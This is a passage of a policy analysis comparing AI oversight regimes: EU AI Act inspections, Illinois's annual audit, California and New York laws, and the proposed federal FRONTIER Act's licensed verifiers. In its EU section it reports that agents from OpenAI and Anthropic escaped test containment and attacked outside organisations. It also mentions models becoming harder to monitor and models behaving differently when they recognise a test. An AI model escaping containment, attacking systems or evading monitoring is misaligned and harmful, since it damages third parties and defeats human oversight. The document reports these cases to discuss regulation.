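| Enough time for each evaluation, given the model's complexity and risk | Leaves the length to the Commission |
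| Explicit access to versions with and without safeguards | Is not explicit, though the general wording probably covers both |

The institute's proposed independence rules were more lenient at first than the table suggests. Because there were so few qualified evaluators, it wanted to let people come straight from a developer until August 2028, and to apply a strict 12-month exclusion only after that. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

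The regulation's lack of a rule on what the Commission must publish may matter most. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal powers over developers, yet it published more about GPT-6.2 Astra than the regulation would require the Commission to publish about any model.

### A hypothetical inspection

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a model in the EU, and members of the scientific panel suspect that the model can attack hospital networks despite its safeguards. Thirty-five of the panel's 60 members vote for an alert. The Commission informs the AI Board and asks the developer for its test results. The results show no serious danger, but the tests lasted two days and used only the version with safeguards.

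After consulting the Board, the AI Office opens an evaluation. In its decision, the Commission gives the developer ten days to provide two versions of the model, one with safeguards and one without, and to let the inspectors train both further on the developer's own servers. It also orders the developer to stop logging the inspectors' work. The developer objects to one of the experts, who did paid work for a rival eight months earlier. The Commission considers the objection and keeps the expert, as the rules allow.

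If the experts find that a moderately skilled user can get around the safeguards in an afternoon, the Commission can request stronger ones. If the developer commits to them, the Commission can make the commitment binding, and the case may end there with no fine and perhaps no public report.

If the developer refuses, the Commission can open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply and can ask to see the file, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts. If the Commission still concludes that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, it can impose a fine of up to 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

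The actual fine could be far lower, because the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and consider any commitments under the Code. The developer can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The same €600 million ceiling would have applied if the developer had refused to let the inspectors in. A company therefore can't count on a smaller penalty for obstruction, though one that expected a devastating result might still refuse access and accept a fine rather than have a finding about its model made public.

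### The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic

Before its new powers took effect in August, the Commission had to negotiate access to models. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe writes that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said such access would become mandatory where necessary under the new powers.

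The Commission had its first serious occasion to use the powers almost immediately. In July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission was talking to both companies by the end of the month, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August it sent its first formal requests to developers, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. MLex reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies.

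Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a summary of the report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the questions, some of which came from the panel, covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

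On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, which implies that it had not yet demanded access to either company's models. It can open proceedings without demanding access, so the first case under these rules may well depend on documents rather than an inspection.

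### The research exemption

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 extends this to product-oriented research, so both companies and universities can rely on the exclusion. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models that a developer uses for research or prototyping before release. Since Article 92 gives the Commission access only to a "general-purpose AI model", a developer could argue that the Commission cannot inspect an unreleased research model.

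One reply is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real company. But OpenAI had meant to keep the test contained, and it is unclear whether an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating outside its test environment. This seems right as policy, but a court would still have to find support for it in the Act's text.

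According to MLex, the Commission answered that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to be very broad.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the Commission's argument in more detail. The Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union", which could include a developer that gives its European staff an unreleased agent to work with. Pistillo reads the Act as exempting research and testing before that point, but as applying once the company puts the model to work internally, unless the company developed and uses the model solely for scientific research.

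This reading would bring a lot of internal use under the Act, but it may not help much with the July incidents. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation, which looks like testing, and staff in San Francisco are not using a system "in the Union". The Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU. MLex reported a later incident in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, but a break-in may not count as output being "used". Both grounds apply to AI systems. For general-purpose models themselves, the Act's scope provision mentions only placing them on the market.

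The Commission probably has a better case where a model was already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was, because Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model's release. Anthropic's position also depends on whether the Claude model involved had been released. The Commission could also examine how the companies assess risks in general. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. As Pistillo notes, the Code calls for assessment throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a developer could reply that this duty applies only to models that eventually reach the market, and OpenAI says its main model in the attack never did.

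### Staff, skills and models outside the market

The Commission's power to inspect models is of limited use without staff who can exercise it. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times gave a similar figure in September and found that budget constraints had hampered enforcement. These 40 people have to read the model reports of every developer in the systemic-risk category, handle replies to information requests, and prepare evaluations. Preparing an evaluation can alone take months, as it did for the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network.

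The Commission can hire outside experts, appoint panel members directly or keep a standing list. It is still working out how to use them and has not yet shown that it can run an inspection. At its November meeting, the panel was defining the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The AI Office was also looking for experts to advise it on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*. An inspection could still succeed, because a small team with employee-level access might learn more in a week than a large one with black-box access could in a month.

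In November, an open letter from three civil society groups, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, for example about computing power and test results. It also called for the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, has also complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like. Trade is one reason for caution in Brussels. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, and both companies now under scrutiny are American.

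Models that never reach the EU market are the hardest case, because hiring more staff would not solve the problem. If a developer sells a model only in the United States, the Commission has no clear right to inspect it, even if criminals could use it to attack a European hospital. The same is true of a model that a company keeps for its own researchers in California, unless the Commission's broad interpretation of placing a model on the market prevails. A developer could also delay its European launch to put off inspections, but it would lose European sales in the meantime, which for most large developers is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

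## Illinois's annual compliance audit

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor, a private firm selected by the developer, will check whether the developer has followed the state's rules and its own safety framework. The European Commission, by contrast, can send experts of its own choosing to test a model. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. No other state had required such audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden.

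The bill, which had sponsors from both parties, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

### Who needs an auditor

SB 315 became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the usual US threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 computing operations, and counts any later fine-tuning by the developer towards it. The audit duty applies only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish some basic facts about each release, but they need neither a framework nor an auditor. The Act does not cover models trained with less computing power, however dangerous they are.

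Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a chatbot that misinforms thousands of families about food benefits.

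The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, even if it never sells the model. Illinois law therefore applies more clearly than EU law to models that developers keep for their own staff.

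### What the auditor checks and sees

The audit covers only section 10 of the Act, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. Section 10 contains the duties on frameworks and release reports and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. An auditor could still examine some incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

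The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had never tested a model could apparently qualify by hiring a few specialists. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

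The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions seem reasonable for a description of how a safeguard against weapons questions works, but they will slow down an auditor who has to compare hundreds of documents.

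The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes a working copy of the model, but the word more naturally means documents. The lack of a right to interviews may be the greater limitation, because the auditor has to explain why a developer departed from the rules, and the reason may not be written down. The auditor does have a legal right to see records, whereas METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate its agents and could examine only the questions OpenAI had agreed to. The Act also sets the questions an Illinois auditor must answer and requires an audit every year.

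### The report and the penalties

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. For each material deviation, it must give an explanation, the developer's rationale and any recommendations for complying better. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people who worked on it, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw.

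The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, on the same grounds. The Act is not entirely consistent here, because another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests. The attorney general could presumably seek the full text in a lawsuit, but giving officials a right to read it from the start would have been simpler, since they must decide whether to sue.

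Only the attorney general can bring a case for breaking the audit or framework rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. The $1 million penalty is also not much more than Brundage and colleagues' guess at the cost of their lightest level of audit. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

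A poor audit report does not itself trigger a penalty. The attorney general would have to show that the developer committed a violation listed in the Act, such as failing to have an audit or failing to comply with its own framework.

### California, New York and the audits they dropped

Illinois based much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws cover the same developers and require a published safety framework and a report with each new release. The main difference is that Illinois also requires an annual compliance audit.

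| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Models above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | To the state emergency management agency, normally every three months | To the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | To an office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months |
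| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's legislature has approved one audit requirement and abandoned another. The one it approved was in SB 1047, a broader bill of 2024 that would have made developers hire outside auditors, created a state board to set auditing standards and let the attorney general request unredacted records. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

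The next year, a committee of the state assembly added an annual audit to SB 53. The audit would have checked developers against their own safety protocols, much as Illinois's will. It would have started only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (July 2025) put it. By September, lawmakers had removed the audit. A second analysis from the same committee, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among the changes they made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

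New York also dropped a third-party audit that had appeared in earlier drafts of its bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains neither of the higher thresholds, for training costs and deaths, that some accounts, including that of Levi and colleagues, still attribute to New York. It also lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting and publication requirements, though that power probably does not extend to making a developer hire an auditor.

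Illinois still appears to be the only state that requires frontier developers to have an audit. In late October 2026, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* also described new laws on AI auditors in Virginia and California, but neither state requires frontier developers to have one. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors. California enacted two laws in September. SB 813 creates a framework for approving independent assessors, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029 and will bar unregistered people from doing certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

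### Developers, trade groups and the White House

Industry groups and companies disagreed over these neighbouring bills. Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Some of these groups may not have had time to respond to the last changes, which included removing the audit.

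OpenAI backed both of California's 2026 laws on auditors and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, Xinhua reported. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws. It argued that the state was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could fragment regulation further.

These positions concern other bills, so they are only a rough guide to how companies view SB 315. But the alliance's objection applies at least as strongly to Illinois, which requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards although the field has agreed on few so far. Illinois has also given auditors until 2028 to prepare, two years less than California's committee thought they needed.

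According to Levi and colleagues, the Trump administration strongly opposes any state law that regulates AI developers. Pritzker said at the signing that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. Congress could pre-empt the Illinois law. Even without pre-emption, the Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law or guidance document if the state has designated it as suitable and it requires a substantially equivalent audit.

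### A skipped biology test

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before releasing any model, it will test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The framework defines release to include wide use by the company's own staff. In March 2028, the company gives a new model to 2,000 employees without running the test, because its biologists are busy with another product.

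The auditor arrives in the autumn, compares the dates on which staff received each model with the company's test records, and finds no biology test for this one. The auditor must decide whether the omission is a "material" deviation, a term the Act does not define, but skipping a promised weapons test would be hard to dismiss as a technicality. The auditor must then describe the omission in the report and give the company's reason, and might recommend that no model reach employees until the biology team has signed a form.

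The company publishes the report within 30 days, perhaps with details of the test redacted. The emergency management agency can read the published version but cannot fine a developer for breaking its framework. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. If the company also announced that it was following its framework, the attorney general can add a claim for a misleading statement, unless the company made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

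None of these people can use the Act to make the company run the test or withdraw the model from its staff. By the time the report appears, employees may have been using the model for eight or nine months. The state might not have learned of the missing test earlier, because the developer's regular reports on internal use summarise "any assessment" it has made, and it made none. A safety employee could have alerted the attorney general in March, with legal protection against retaliation, and that may well be faster.

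The example depends on how the framework defines release. The Act's own term, "deploy", covers only making a model available to third parties. If the framework had promised the test only before a release to customers, the company would have kept its promise. The company would still have had to describe how it manages risks from internal use, but it could have chosen a weaker method than a test. A developer whose 2,000 employees all work in California might also contest Illinois's authority over them, because the Act's section on frameworks and audits has no geographic limit. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state, which MultiState suggests may help it withstand legal challenges.

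### A framework that never promised the test

Suppose the framework doesn't mention a biology test, but instead has five employees discuss each new model's biological risks and score them from one to five. The group meets for an hour, gives the model a two and files its minutes. The auditor finds the minutes and reports that the company has substantially complied, even though the model might still be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen.

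A framework that ignored biology would be harder to defend, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons and developers must describe their thresholds for dangerous abilities. But the Act does not prescribe a test or set a minimum quality for one. Illinois largely copied its list of topics from California's SB 53, and the committee analysing that bill observed that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

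An auditor could also use the ban on misleading statements, which is in the section that the auditor checks, to question a company's risk assessment. If the company had told the public that its model posed little biological risk, the auditor could ask whether an hour's discussion supported that claim. This is probably as close as the audit comes to judging whether an assessment is adequate. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect many companies, and an auditor that wants to be hired again may interpret the job more narrowly.

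Developers can also withdraw a promise by changing their frameworks, as long as they publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could apparently delete the biology test on 1 March, give the model to its staff on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March, and the auditor could still confirm that it had met the deadline.

### Who writes the standard

Critics object that the developer writes the standard for its own audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee that added audits to SB 53, described the same arrangement as the basis of that bill. Developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", she said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), and would then have to publish and follow them. The penalties may even encourage weak promises, because a developer that commits to a demanding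 test and misses it once risks a fine, while one that promises "appropriate testing" runs little risk. Competition for customers and staff might encourage stronger promises, but probably not by much on a subject as technical as pathogen tests.

Defenders can reply that an auditor can check compliance now, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure adequacy. An auditor can determine as a matter of fact whether the company ran a promised test before the promised date. That finding would already be an advance, because outsiders mostly cannot see how a developer gets from its published framework to a decision to use a model. The assessment of internal controls could also expose a safety team that has responsibility on paper but no power to delay a launch.

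This reply is a convincing reason to begin with compliance audits, but a less convincing defence of leaving the contents of the framework so open. Legislators could require some test for each risk they name without deciding what score is acceptable, and an auditor could check that the developer had run it. The EU's Code of Practice already requires roughly this for four named risks, though only for models going on the market and not for those in internal use. Under such a rule, an arrangement like the five employees and their minutes would fail the audit.

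The published reports may help build the case for a stricter rule. If one developer's report describes months of work by outside biologists and another's describes an hour-long meeting, legislators will be able to compare them, unless too much is redacted. The emergency management agency must produce its first annual report by 1 January 2029 and can recommend changes to the Act. It may have few audits to draw on by then, because the Act requires developers to hire an auditor each year from 2028 but sets no deadline for completing the audit.

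## The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer follows its own framework. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make the very largest developers also hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party. No US law appears to require such an adequacy assessment yet.

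### Who would need a verifier

The bill applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. It sorts them into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including affiliated companies' revenue and spending.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
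| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier |

A developer enters a tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. For example, an investor-funded laboratory might spend $12 billion in three years on a model for its own researchers and earn $20 million from a few contracts. It would spend enough for the top tier but earn too little even for the middle one. It would therefore not need a framework, an auditor or a verifier, but it would still have to report serious incidents and publish a report if it released the model.

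Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, defends the tiers as a way to spare start-ups. He says in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". That is a good reason for the spending test but hardly one for the revenue test, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI is not a small start-up, whatever it earns. The revenue test mainly exempts well-funded laboratories that have little to sell yet, some of which may be working on very capable models in private. The state laws have a similar gap, since their fullest duties also depend on revenue.

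The Commerce Department could not close the gap by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. The definition of an affiliate also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers control "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct ownership, so a laboratory might argue that the revenue of a parent company that owns it outright does not count toward the revenue threshold.

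### Regulatory markets and California's SB 813

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed a version of the licensed private verifier before the bill did. It argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to voters. Under the proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government can withdraw the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes.

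Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, turned a similar idea into legislation. It first called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, co-founder Andrew Freedman traces the proposal to Fathom's research on how the United States governed earlier frontier technologies. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that by October 2025 Fathom was looking for more state lawmakers to introduce bills on voluntary testing panels, with some legal immunity for companies that met safety standards.

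California's SB 813 was the main test of this approach, and lawmakers weakened the reward for developers at each stage. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by AI that one of the private bodies had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, certification would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The January 2026 version used the term "independent verification organizations" and planned a state commission on AI safety. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as that bill's source.

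The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has neither the immunity nor the commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system that passed an audit under a standard identified through this process, the audit result is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

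California was left with a way to approve verifiers but little reason for developers to use them. The federal bill makes verification compulsory for the top tier and offers immunity to the verifier instead of the developer. It is weaker in one respect than what Hadfield and Clark proposed, because their private regulators would set rules that customers had to follow, whereas the bill's verifiers recommend corrections.

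### Getting and losing a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers and would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them, how it would keep its methods up to date, and who would do the work.

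The Under Secretary must find both that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses meet the bill's safety standard. No assessor can ensure that, so an official who disliked the scheme could use the wording to reject every applicant.

Such an official could stop the scheme altogether by never licensing a verifier. Very large developers need not hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the first licence followed on 1 October, developers would have until 1 October 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until the following spring.

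The rules on losing a licence are more original. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the verifier's plan was materially misleading, if the verifier departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence or breaks its duties under the bill, or if technology has made its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model the verifier verified turns out to fall short of the safety standard, unless the verifier shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out.

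This gives verifiers a reason to be candid about a weakness, because they have a defence only if they reported it. It also gives them a reason to fill reports with minor recommendations, in case one later proves important. The bigger difficulty is discovering that a verifier was wrong, because catastrophes are rare and a careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years before anyone was hurt. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, but revocation is likely to be a credible threat only if the Under Secretary does so fairly often.

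A verifier may subcontract parts of the work to specialists, who must meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. The verifier remains responsible for the result. This partly addresses Buck's concern that one organisation rarely has the skills both to test models and to judge existing evidence, since a firm skilled in examining governance could hire biologists and hackers for the tests. The licensing rules would have to settle how much independence is enough, including whether an evaluator may accept free credits to use a developer's models, as METR did from OpenAI.

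### What the verifier may see

The developer must give the verifier timely access, on request, to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. The verifier could therefore interview the staff who decided that a model was ready, and "systems" presumably includes the model. Under Illinois law, the auditor is entitled only to "materials".

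It is less certain how deeply the verifier could look inside the model. Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, which covers the verifier's access, does not mention model weights, training data or source code by name, although Section 9, which limits state laws, does. A verifier could argue that it reasonably needs activations or weights to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer might reply that a long black-box test is enough. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments could settle such arguments in advance. Otherwise the developer would probably win many of them, at least at first, because the verifier works under a contract that the developer could decline to renew.

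Two clauses strengthen the verifier's position. One requires security rules to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the other requires the verifier to describe any material limit on its access in its report. If a developer refused to let the verifier see a model's chains of thought, the Under Secretary would probably learn of the refusal from that report. The bill guarantees no minimum period for testing, but the verifier works continuously, so it would not have to do all its testing just before a release, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

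All of this applies to models a company uses internally as well as those it sells. The bill is much clearer on this point than the EU AI Act, whose application to unreleased models is in dispute. A verifier could examine how a developer supervised thousands of agents working on its own research, even if the developer never offered the underlying model to customers. On the day the bill was introduced, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, cited a recent case in which an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment.

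### Weighing benefits against risks

A verifier judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Catastrophic risk has roughly the same meaning as in Illinois law, including the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Mitigation is acceptable when it is enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

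Under this standard, the verifier could criticize the five employees in Illinois who spent an hour scoring a model's biological risks, even if their company had followed its framework exactly. It could report that their meeting was no basis for judging whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

Comparing benefits and risks is much harder. In the simplest case, a verifier would multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do and compare the result with the expected benefits. Suppose the verifier thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that kills 20,000 people. The expected loss is two lives a year. If the model also speeds up medical research enough to save 50 lives a year, it passes comfortably. But if the true chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is 100 lives a year and the model fails.

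Nobody can currently estimate such chances well enough to tell these two cases apart with much confidence. An evaluation can show that a model can take over a simulated company network, as the UK institute's did, but it doesn't give the probability that a criminal will get past the safeguards, choose a hospital and succeed. Estimates of benefits are no more reliable, and the developer will usually have the most data on those benefits and the strongest interest in a high figure. Experts in hacking or virology may not be qualified to check a forecast of economic growth.

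The standard is also based on the model's overall balance of benefit and risk, not on whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost. In the example, a filter that halved the risk would save an expected one life a year. But the model passes without the filter, so the definition gives the verifier no clear ground for insisting on it, even if it were cheap. The more useful a model is expected to be, the more risk the standard allows. Developers expect enormous benefits from their most capable models, so the standard could allow those models to pose a good deal of risk.

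Weighing benefits still has some merit. Medicine regulators do it, and a rule that ignored benefits would either tolerate dangers that bring no gain or ban useful products over tiny risks. But a patient who takes a medicine usually receives both the benefit and the side effects, whereas people killed in a pandemic that a model helped cause might never have used the model. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by specifying in the minimum requirements how verifiers should estimate benefits, or by requiring them to report the risk separately so that officials could see both.

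### A report delivered on 1 March

The verifier decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it before the government reads it. For a report delivered on 1 March, the latest dates for what follows are:

| Date | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Developer | Tell the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommended correction |
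| 22 March | Verifier | Give the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 March | Developer | File a post-assessment report with the Under Secretary, including the opinion; publish a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report |
| 1 September | Verifier | Deliver the next report |

The verifier has seven days from the day the developer's reply arrives to give its opinion, so the deadline is 22 March only if the developer takes its full 14 days to reply.

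Suppose the verifier finds in its March report that a moderately skilled user can bypass the safeguards against help with biological weapons. It recommends a stronger filter and a limit on who may use the model for laboratory work. On 15 March, the developer agrees to the filter but rejects the limit because it would lose too many customers. A week later, the verifier gives its opinion that the filter alone is inadequate. The Under Secretary, who has known about the weakness since 1 March, may not see that opinion until the end of the month.

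The bill does not clearly penalize a developer for rejecting a recommendation. A developer that replies late, blocks access or materially misleads the government in its filing faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A reply that came ten days late could therefore cost $10 million. But section 5 contains no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. It requires the developer to describe its response to the corrections but never states that the developer must make them. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might include rejecting a recommendation. However, the phrase appears in a list about supervising verifiers and may refer only to them.

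Fathom, which supports the bill, considers this a priority for improvement and wants the government to have more tools for pushing companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A modest version would let the Under Secretary order a correction after the verifier had twice found the developer's response inadequate. The developer could still propose another solution, and the verifier's opinion would have some practical effect.

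The public would learn less than the Under Secretary. By 31 March the developer must publish the report on its safeguards, but it need not publish the verifier's later opinion of the developer's response. A reader might therefore learn that the company had a problem and had promised a filter, but not that the verifier thought the filter was insufficient.

Developers also do not have to wait for an assessment before releasing a model. The developer in the example could put a more capable model on sale on 2 March, before the verifier had reported on it. The Act provides for scrutiny after release in two ways. The verifier must send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that new information or changes to a model mean an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time.

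### Emergencies, lawsuits and secrecy

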